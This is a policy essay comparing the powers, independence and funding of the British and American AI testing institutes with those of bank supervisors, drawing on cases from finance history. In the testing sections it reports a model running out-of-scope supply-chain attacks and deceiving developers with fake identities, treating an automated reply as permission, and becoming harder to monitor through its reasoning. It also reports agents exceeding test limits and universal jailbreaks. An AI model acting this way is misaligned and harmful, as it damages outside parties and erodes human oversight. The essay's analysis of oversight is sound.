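A licensed firm must keep meeting the conditions of its licence, and the supervisor can act if it fails any of them, whereas a company that needs no licence can operate freely until someone shows that it broke the law or harmed somebody. In the payments example, the supervisor can act on the weak controls before a thief exploits them. Under section 1818, it can also act when it has reasonable cause to believe that a bank is "about to engage" in an unsafe practice. If it approved a merger with a written condition and the bank breaches that condition, it can issue an order and impose a penalty, whether or not anyone lost money.

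Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a bank must satisfy "threshold conditions" for as long as it has permission to do business. It must, for example, have adequate resources and be open to effective supervision. If a bank fails a condition, or is likely to, the Prudential Regulation Authority or the Financial Conduct Authority can restrict or cancel its permission. The two regulators can also impose requirements, ban individuals and levy fines with no statutory maximum. Firms can challenge these decisions before an independent tribunal.

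The Prudential Regulation Authority can withdraw a British bank's permission solely because it cannot understand the bank's business well enough to supervise it. AI developers face no equivalent condition. OpenAI needs no permission to release a model, so a tester who thinks a release unwise has to persuade the company not to go ahead.

### What an institute can do with a bad result

An institute that finds a fault in a model can tell the developer, brief ministers or publish its findings. Telling the developer is the quickest way to get the fault fixed. Briefing ministers has little direct effect in Britain, because they have no general power to stop a model's release either, though it may help persuade them to seek one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been careful about how far its advice goes. Its first public survey of AI capabilities was "not intended to make policy recommendations",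 according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from its parent department, DSIT. AISI has since become bolder, and on 12 October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. Developers may follow or ignore this advice.

Publication also helps people who might be harmed by a model's abilities. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the models' safeguards were off and no human defenders were watching. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence, responded by recommending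 that they take systems off the internet where they can and repair weaknesses within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. This advice was sensible, but it left the possible victims to do the work and pay for it.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, but published its main finding on 28 September. In simulated security tests, Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task. These were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will later install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra used fake identities to deceive the developers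 of the software it attacked. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits plainer, Astra still did this occasionally.

Some of the behaviour is hard to interpret. The older models never asked for permission first, but Astra often did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

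AISI measured the 29.2% in a simulation with OpenAI's classifiers, separate programs that block this kind of activity, switched off, so the figure does not estimate how often the released product attacks anyone. No real system was at risk. The main limitation AISI named was that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. AISI still thought it "possible" that the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

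OpenAI's own measurements suggest the opposite. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to the system card, the technical account published with the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports fewer destructive actions in realistic office settings. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse when it has a hacking task and no classifiers. Neither organisation could rule out that the model recognised that it was being tested.

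OpenAI disclosed the unfavourable evidence. Its system card described independent tests with very similar results, although the launch announcement left them out, as the security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes. OpenAI also released Astra with more monitoring and stricter isolation, the kind of measures that AISI later suggested might be necessary. But OpenAI alone decided whether they were adequate. It had also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which could make the model harder to monitor, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. A bank supervisor with a comparable doubt about a new trading system could order the bank to keep the system switched off until the bank had shown that its controls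 worked.

### Faults that developers fixed

In other cases developers acted quickly on an institute's findings. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. Under some conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the company fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

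AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave AISI's testers unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed, and let them see its internal monitoring. The testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies and training its classifiers further.

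Anthropic gave both institutes access at several stages of development. Their findings included a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company then redesigned part of its safeguards, because a patch would have left similar attacks open. NIST also credits CAISI's research and evaluations with security improvements at both companies.

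These cases suggest that an institute without powers can work with a company's engineers day to day to fix a fault, which examiners seldom do. A company that expected a penalty for each weakness might show its testers less. The results over time are also encouraging. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak but needed several hours by late 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and the developers' own work presumably accounts for much of the improvement.

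The evidence has two weaknesses. First, it comes mainly from the companies and from institutes that depend on them for access, and a company has little reason to publicise a finding it rejected. Second, the companies wanted to fix these faults anyway, because a hijacked agent is bad for business. Neither company describes delaying or withdrawing a model on an institute's advice.

A developer can also respond to findings by reconsidering the testing. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents live internet access without telling them clearly how they could use it, and OpenAI noted that AISI saw this as a possible cause. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI then said it would review its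 procedures for outside testing. That was a reasonable precaution, but a bank would not have the same option. If its examiners made a mistake, it could complain to their agency but could not change the terms of the next examination.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after AISI published its Astra results, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised to maintain internal controls, with an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

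Auditors and board committees do the checking under the accord, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". From 2017 to 2020 Clayton chaired the SEC, which can demand a broker's records and seek penalties for false ones. If he is the overseer Trump meant, he can question a signatory about a bad audit, but the accord gives him no power to order a correction.

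If a bank breaks a written agreement with its supervisor, section 1818 allows the agency to issue a cease-and-desist order and impose a first-tier penalty of up to $12,567 a day. The agency has to show only that the bank signed the agreement and broke it. If a signatory of the accord dismissed its auditor, the government would have to show that the company had broken some other law.

US regulators might already be able to penalise a company that breaks a safety accord. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about its safety controls, and the SEC can act against a listed company that misleads investors about them. Both powers depend on deception, so neither would apply to a company that openly announced it was leaving the accord.

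### Reputation, customers and courts

Defenders of voluntary arrangements can argue that AI developers already face enough pressure. A company with a reputation for dangerous models loses business customers, the people it harms can sue, and bad publicity can lead to new laws. The documented fixes fit this view, as does OpenAI's decision to publish unfavourable test results in its own system card.

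The comparison with banks also supports it to some extent, because AI developers' customers have no equivalent of deposit insurance and so have more reason than bank depositors to choose carefully.

But customers mostly push for their own protection. A business that uses Astra wants it to resist hijacking and leave the business's files intact. Someone whose software Astra tampered with while working for another customer may never have dealt with OpenAI, and has no contract to cancel. Concern for its reputation also puts little pressure on the company when outsiders cannot see what happened or cannot tell whose model was responsible.

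Courts protect outsiders, but usually only after they have been harmed. A claimant must show who caused the damage, which is difficult when an agent acted through false identities, and a very large disaster could cost more than the company is worth. A court can sometimes forbid an action in advance, but someone has to bring a case with evidence that injury is likely. Before a release, the developer and its invited testers hold most of that evidence.

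Competition can also discourage caution, and RAND, an American research organisation, cites it as one limit on companies' voluntary security commitments. A developer loses very little money by fixing a flaw in a day, but could lose a great deal by holding back a finished model for three months while competitors sell theirs. Its reputation, its customers and the courts are least likely to make it wait when the danger is mainly to other people.

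## Mandate, money and independence, and the turn to security in 2025

A bank supervisor's findings can cost a powerful company large sums, so the supervisor needs protection from the company and from politicians who might take its side, and financial law provides much of it. The British and American AI safety institutes depend on the government of the day for their mission, money and leaders. In 2025, both governments changed the mission without a legislative vote.

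### What the law protects at a bank supervisor

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) are the international standard for a supervisor's legal position. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess countries against them, although they are not binding.

Under Principle 1, legislation must define the supervisor's objectives and put the safety and soundness of banks first. In 2023, British ministers needed an act of Parliament to make the PRA give more weight to economic growth, and the act kept to this order by making growth a secondary objective.

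Under Principle 2, which covers independence, the head of the authority should have a minimum term. The government should be able to dismiss them only for incapacity, misconduct or another reason specified in law, and it must publish the reason. The supervisor should also have full discretion over how it acts on each bank, so that a minister cannot have an order withdrawn.

The same principle calls for legal protection for staff. If a bank could personally sue an examiner who wrongly concluded that its loans were bad and so caused it to lose a merger, the threat alone might make other examiners more timid. The law should therefore protect staff who acted in good faith, including against the cost of defending themselves, even after they leave. The institutes are not much worse off here, since their staff have the ordinary protection of government employees.

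The difference in funding is larger. The Basel Committee requires funding that does not undermine the supervisor's autonomy and that pays for enough skilled staff, outside experts, training and technology. It does not prescribe a source, but many supervisors, including the PRA and the FCA in Britain and the OCC in the United States, charge levies on the firms they supervise. A levy protects the supervisor from a legislature that wants to punish it through the annual budget. But American banks can choose a state charter over a national one, so an OCC that is much stricter than the states risks losing banks and the levies they pay.

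### What American supervisors have lost since 2025

President Trump began to bring these agencies under closer control on 18 February 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires independent regulatory agencies to send every significant rule to the White House for review before publication. The White House budget office sets performance standards for agency heads, and each agency must create a White House liaison post. The consultancy PwC's *Executive orders on agency authority and Fed supervision views* (2025) lists the OCC, the FDIC, the SEC and the Federal Reserve among the agencies covered. The order applies to the Federal Reserve's supervision of financial firms but not to its monetary policy.

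Examiners do not have to send their findings about individual banks to the White House. But the order also makes the President's and the Attorney General's readings of the law binding on every federal employee. If the Attorney General decided that a risky practice was not "unsafe or unsound" under the statute, the OCC's lawyers could not argue otherwise in a case against a bank.

The budget office may also stop an agency from using its congressional appropriation for particular activities. This matters to the SEC, whose budget Congress votes on each year, but much less to the OCC, which is funded by fees that Congress has exempted from the budget office's control over the release of funds.

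On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect such officials from dismissal without cause. In a second case that day, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office for the time being. The L.A. Times' *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts relied on a national tradition of protecting central banking from political interference. The Court left open whether Trump had good cause to dismiss Cook.

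The exception may not protect all of the Federal Reserve's bank supervision. The law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) points out that the Court barred Congress from giving the Federal Reserve "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Barrett asked in dissent whether all the Federal Reserve's existing regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy, and the majority did not settle the question.

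The heads of the SEC and the FDIC have lost their protection against dismissal, an important safeguard by the Basel standard. The Comptroller of the Currency never really had it, because the banking statute lets the president remove the Comptroller after giving the Senate reasons. The OCC has examined national banks under that arrangement for most of its history, which suggests that duties fixed by statute probably matter more than limits on dismissal. A president can now appoint more lenient supervisors, but they must still examine every insured bank on the statutory timetable until Congress changes it.

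Congress would face the same limits if it created an AI regulator. It apparently could not protect the regulator's head from dismissal, and it could not easily put the job inside the Federal Reserve.

### Britain drops the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the defence ministry's research laboratory and, through a new criminal misuse team, with the Home Office. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

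Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change". This was mostly true, because bias had been only one example under one of the institute's four original subjects for testing. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, and its later work largely fits that description. It kept testing safeguards, and its tests of GPT-6 Astra concerned human control as much as security. But people worried about a model that treats job applicants unfairly would now have to look elsewhere in government.

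When Kyle announced the new name, he also presented an agreement with Anthropic to find uses for AI in public services and the wider economy, which raises a question about AISI's independence. The government's Sovereign AI unit, which made the agreement, was in the same department as AISI, which tests Anthropic's models. There is no sign that the agreement made any test more lenient. But Parliament has never ranked AISI's testing above the department's interest in attracting AI companies, whereas it has ranked the PRA's objectives.

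### Two new names in Washington

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as complaining of "censorship and regulations" and promising that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", though the old institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

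Many of CAISI's new tasks would have suited the old institute. It was to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. But it was also to assess foreign AI systems for backdoors, which give attackers hidden access, and for other covert malicious behaviour. Lutnick also wanted it to "enhance US innovation" and to guard against what the administration considered overreach by foreign regulators.

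These additions could bias the tests. A CAISI finding that a Chinese model is less secure than an American one may well be right, but it would also serve a goal the Commerce Department has set for the centre. Readers abroad therefore have reason to ask for the underlying data.

The international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. In 2026 NIST did the same with its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the renamed consortium kept a working group on risks and impacts and another on bias and the limitations of generative tools. The British government, by contrast, had removed bias from AISI's remit when it renamed the institute.

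The second American renaming had more to do with vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies must now use "super intelligence" in official communications and in documents that no statute requires, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at about this time, presumably because of the order.

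### A director for four days

Changes in who runs CAISI have mattered more than changes to its name. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Transformer is an AI news site that argues for a stronger CAISI, and its main funder also pays for work on AI safety. However, ABC News also reports that the director was fired within days. Under the Basel standard, a government may remove the head of a bank supervisor only for a reason recognised in law, and it must make that reason public.

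The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, would fill in. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

By then the White House was taking a more direct role. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. Four weeks after the report, two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press,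 saying that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account confirms that the three officials have moved.

Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from AISI, which tests them for a foreign government. If the plan goes ahead, the officials who test models for the American government will answer partly to Cairncross.

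Trump's Super Intelligence Force also brings AI policy closer to the president. Its leaders report to him and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. The FTC is investigating several of the companies the force will work with. Since the ruling in Slaughter's case, Trump has been able to dismiss Ferguson at will.

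There is a reasonable argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested them only days before the restrictions took effect. Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If CAISI's testers had worked for one of those advisers, their results might have had more influence. ABC News reports that supporters also expect the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Both could happen, because an adviser with the power to promote CAISI's findings could also suppress the unfavourable ones.

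### What CAISI stopped publishing

In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down part of a web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of particular models, according to Transformer, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

The centre still publishes some research, although ABC News describes it as having stopped altogether. In October 2026 CAISI and two other federal security bodies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their operators' limits during training or testing. On 24 November, CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone beyond what they already know.

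DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose, also came out after the second renaming. CAISI developed it with Scale AI under a partnership announced in February 2025, before either name change. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried about 30 models on it and that the best got roughly 67% right. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

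CAISI still publishes methods but no longer publishes its own assessments of named models. A change in who controlled publication is a more likely cause than the changes to the institute's name, because the assessments stopped a year after the name lost "safety" and three months before it gained "super intelligence". The administration does not seem to have explained its decision.

Some secrecy is justified, because a report that describes exactly how a model helped to plan an attack could help an attacker. But a bank supervisor can keep a finding secret and still have the problem fixed, whereas if CAISI doesn't publish a finding, it can only try to persuade the developer or someone else in government.

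### Sixty-six million pounds and ten million dollars

AISI has about £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. CAISI's regular allocation is $10 million, which ABC News reported in November 2026 as about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer puts CAISI's total for the year at about $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. By that count, AISI has almost six times as much money. It also has more than three times the staff.

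The FCA, a financial supervisor, employs about 5,000 people and spends more than £700 million a year, nearly all of it from fees on firms. That is more than ten times AISI's budget, but the FCA oversees tens of thousands of firms. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so AISI is well funded for the number of companies it studies. More importantly, the FCA can raise its fees when its work grows, after consulting the firms that pay them, whereas AISI has to compete for money with its department's other priorities.

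The gap between the two institutes shows in what developers publish. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive, but the companies chose what to list, and CAISI may have reported some findings privately. CAISI did find serious flaws in an OpenAI product in 2025.

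Neither AISI nor CAISI has a statutory basis, so the lack of one cannot explain why AISI is so much stronger. Political support explains more. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. AISI owes these advantages to the government's goodwill, and CAISI's recent history shows what can happen to an institute in the same legal position when a government's priorities change.

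### The price of a security mission

The turn to security probably helped AISI gain that support. It also has a practical justification. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, a tester may need classified information that a private evaluator cannot lawfully hold. Testers can also make their tests more realistic by drawing on what intelligence agencies know about how hostile states attack computer networks.

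Developers have their own reasons to cooperate with a security body, since they want help protecting their models from foreign spies. In 2026 OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That is evidence that companies value CAISI's work, but a company risks little by supporting a tester that cannot give it orders.

Dangers without an obvious attacker may get less attention. A model that gives many people poor medical advice, or that gradually leads officials to stop checking its work, could do serious harm without any crime or foreign plot. The British and American announcements do not forbid research on such harms, but a director who has to justify next year's budget to security officials will find it easier to request money for cyberattack tests.

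A security mission also raises the question of whose security the institute protects. A model that is good at finding flaws in software threatens every country that uses the software, but the government that tests the model first may see an advantage in knowing about the flaws before others do. Bank supervisors also have divided loyalties and sometimes shield their own country's banks, but they seldom have a reason to want a weakness at a foreign bank to stay open. An institute close to an intelligence service faces a real temptation to leave flaws unreported so that they stay open, and its foreign partners cannot tell from a summary of its results what it has left out.

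## What finance shows about supervision with and without legal powers

Financial supervisors have sometimes lacked legal powers over the firms they watched. British banks before 1979 and the largest American investment banks from 2004 to 2008 accepted supervision largely voluntarily, much as AI developers now accept testing by AISI and CAISI. Each arrangement ended after a crisis. But supervisors with full legal powers have also let large banks fail, so the two crises alone are not enough evidence that missing powers were to blame.

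### The Bank of England before 1979

For most of the twentieth century the Bank of England supervised British banks mainly by talking to them. A small department, the Discount Office, read banks' accounts and met their managers, and bankers joked that the Governor could discipline a bank by raising his eyebrows. The Bank of England Act 1946 allowed the Bank to request information from bankers and, with the Treasury's approval, give them directions, but it appears never to have issued a formal direction.

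The Bank's influence came from things that banks wanted. It chose which banks' bills (short-term IOUs) it would buy, and a bank on that list could borrow more cheaply. The Bank could also lend to a bank in difficulty. A banker who ignored the Governor's advice risked losing both advantages.

The Bank had much less influence over firms that did not have these advantages to lose. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, dozens of small lenders, the "fringe" or secondary banks, grew quickly by borrowing from companies and other banks and lending the money to property developers. Many held a certificate from the Board of Trade that exempted them from the law on moneylenders. The certificate helped them do business as banks, but no public body checked whether they were sound.

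In November 1973 one of these firms, London and County Securities, could not renew its deposits, and depositors began to withdraw money from similar firms. The Bank persuaded the big high-street banks to join it in supporting the firms that looked solvent, an operation bankers called the "lifeboat". The support peaked at more than £1 billion. Parliament later passed the Banking Act 1979, which required firms to get the Bank's permission before taking deposits from the public.

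The crisis had causes besides informal supervision. The authorities had lifted limits on bank lending in 1971, property prices had soared, and the Bank raised its main interest rate to 13% in November 1973. The Bank had also never claimed to supervise most of the fringe banks, so their collapse is weak evidence of how well supervision by consent worked at the banks it did supervise. The lifeboat also depended on consent, and it probably prevented a worse crisis. The 1979 Act was only partly a response to the crisis, because a 1977 European directive required Britain to set up a system of bank authorisation anyway.

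The failure of Johnson Matthey Bankers in 1984 is better evidence against relying on consent. The 1979 Act divided firms into "recognised banks", which had the best reputations, and "licensed deposit-takers". The Bank had weaker powers over the recognised banks and went on supervising them largely through trust. In October 1984 it had to rescue Johnson Matthey Bankers, a recognised bank that had lent far too much to a few borrowers. This was only one bank, but it belonged to the group of established firms for which the informal method was supposed to work best. Parliament abolished the distinction between the two groups in the Banking Act 1987.

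AISI can offer developers expert testing and a good relationship with the British government. A developer that values neither has little reason to cooperate, much like a fringe bank.

### Five investment banks that could leave

American investment banks traded securities and advised companies but took few ordinary deposits, and no banking agency supervised the largest independent groups as a whole. The SEC had legal powers over each group's broker-dealer, the subsidiary that traded for customers. It had no such powers over the parent company or most of its other businesses, where trouble could start and spread to the broker-dealer.

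In 2004 the SEC tried to fill this gap with the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A broker-dealer could apply for an exemption from the SEC's standard capital rule and calculate its capital by an alternative method. In return, its parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. Another reason to join was that SEC supervision let the firms' European operations avoid oversight by the European Union, according to *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority*, a post on the securities enforcement blog SEC Actions. The SEC directly supervised five groups under the programme: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

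Bear Stearns held a large amount of mortgage-backed securities. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was short of cash, and lenders refused to renew even loans with good collateral. By Sunday it had agreed to sell itself to JP Morgan, with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

The SEC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, then audited the programme with help from a finance professor. According to the resulting report, *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), Bear Stearns collapsed despite meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The auditors did not recalculate the bank's figures, but they concluded that its collapse raised serious questions about whether the requirements were adequate.

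SEC staff had also seen several of the dangers in advance. They knew before Bear Stearns joined the programme that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded the bank's own limits, but they made no effort to limit them. They also knew that its leverage, the amount it borrowed relative to its shareholders' money, was high. A firm that borrows $30 for every $1 of shareholders' money loses all of that $1 if its assets fall by a little over 3%. The programme set no limit on leverage, and the staff did not ask Bear Stearns to reduce it.

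The staff found other weaknesses in how Bear Stearns managed its mortgage risk. At various times the bank's risk managers lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and they worked so closely with the traders that their independence was doubtful. The bank also failed to update its models when conditions changed. The auditors concluded that the staff had missed opportunities to press the bank on these weaknesses. They also found no record that the staff had discussed with the bank what would happen if the mortgage market seized up while the mortgages themselves were going bad.

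On 26 September 2008, Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, announced that he was ending the programme. By then Lehman had said it would file for bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a takeover, and the two remaining firms were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox said that recent months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that firms' freedom to leave at any time made the programme's mandate look weaker and the programme less effective. He attributed the inspector general's main findings to the SEC's lack of specific legal authority over the parent companies.

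Cox had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it moved the blame from his agency to Congress. The audit fits another explanation at least as well, because it mostly describes staff who did not press the bank, and its main findings include no case in which Bear Stearns refused a request. A companion audit found that the same SEC division was also lax where it had legal authority. Nearly a third of the broker-dealers required to file certain risk reports had not done so, and the division had not enforced the requirement. It studied the filings of only six of 146 firms in depth.

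Cox could still be partly right. Staff who expect a firm to leave if they push too hard may decide not to ask for changes, and an audit of their files would show only that they had not asked. A bank that left would have lost its capital exemption and perhaps its protection from European oversight, so the threat to leave had limits. A developer that ends its testing agreement with AISI or CAISI faces no comparable legal consequence.

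The inspector general did not claim that the failures of supervision caused Bear Stearns's collapse. A compulsory programme with the same capital rules would also have found that the firm met them. Compulsory supervision also failed that year at Washington Mutual, a bank with about $300 billion in assets, whose collapse was the largest bank failure in American history. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) recounts that a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed action by two federal agencies with legal powers.

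### When supervisors leave, and when they pay more attention

Bear Stearns and the fringe banks each failed for several reasons. Researchers can separate those reasons more easily when supervision changes for some banks and not others. Two Federal Reserve economists, Kandrac and Schlusche, used a 1983 office move for this purpose in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018).

The move affected savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took insured deposits and mostly made home loans. Examiners, who worked for a federal board in Washington, checked thrifts' accounts for breaches of the rules, but could not demand corrections or judge what the loans were worth. Supervisors, who worked for twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, read the examiners' reports, visited thrifts and pressed their directors to fix faults. An earlier draft, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), traces this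 division of duties to lobbying by the thrift industry, whose leaders thought examiners had used too much discretion in the Great Depression.

In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. In its supervision division, 37 of the 48 people resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they had to cover almost 500 thrifts. The official reason for the move was better transport, which was unrelated to the condition of the thrifts, and the rules stayed the same.

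The study uses the accounts of federally chartered thrifts from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. It compares how thrifts in the district changed after the move with how thrifts elsewhere changed over the same period. The main measure is the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property loans, construction loans and certain subsidiaries. These investments were riskier than home loans, and Congress had only recently given thrifts more freedom to make them.

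After the supervisors left, this share rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, after adjusting for differences between the banks and their local economies. The gap later exceeded seven points. The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. They reported slightly better capital ratios, but only because they used more accounting items that inflated the figures. Their core capital fell by about one percentage point relative to other thrifts.

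For a thrift with $100 million in assets, seven extra percentage points meant $7 million more in risky investments. The average thrift in the mid-1980s had regulatory capital of about 3.5% of its assets, or $3.5 million in this example. Losing half the extra investments would have eliminated that capital.

Texas had an oil and property boom, which could have produced the same pattern without any change in supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas, which depended little on oil, with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. They found the same increase in risk in Arkansas. Commercial banks in the affected district, which faced the same local economy but had different supervisors who had not resigned, showed no such increase.

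The extra risk stopped growing when outside supervisors arrived. In early 1986 the other districts agreed to send 250 staff for an intensive six-week effort, and enforcement actions then rose sharply. Officials also sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, largely because of what the visiting staff found.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the thrifts' insurance fund roughly $5.4 billion. This estimate is less certain than the change in lending. They multiplied the estimated rise in risk by the link between risk and failure at thrifts in other districts, a calculation they call naive. The thrifts had very little capital and new freedom to take risks, so the effect of losing supervision might be smaller at stronger banks.

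AISI and CAISI resemble the thrift examiners more than the supervisors, because they find faults but cannot require anyone to fix them. The district lost far more supervisors than examiners, but examinations also fell by 28%, and many shrank from several days to part of one. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), the published version of the study, covers both losses. The 2021 study therefore does not show how the thrifts would have behaved if only the supervisors had left and the examiners had kept up their usual work, or that finding facts without the power to act is nearly worthless.

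A second study, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016, revised 2019), looks at banks that got more attention from supervisors than usual. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies through twelve districts, whose boundaries date from its founding. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A mid-sized bank can therefore be among the largest in one district but not in another. The study used confidential records of supervisors' working hours from 2006 to 2014 to check whether a bank's size relative to others in its district affected how much attention it received.

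Banks in roughly the top five of their district received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Economists matched them with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. Bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of the top-ranked banks' lending, and their earnings were steadier. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility. The economists found no significant loss of growth or profit, which weakens the common objection that close supervision holds firms back.

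These figures are less reliable than those from the office move, because no sudden event changed the banks' supervision. A top-ranked bank may differ from its match in unmeasured ways, such as facing weaker local competition. The estimate of extra attention also changed a lot between versions. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, first put it at 15% to 50% more hours. The matching excluded the very largest banks, and the study cannot show which of the supervisors' activities in those extra hours made the difference.

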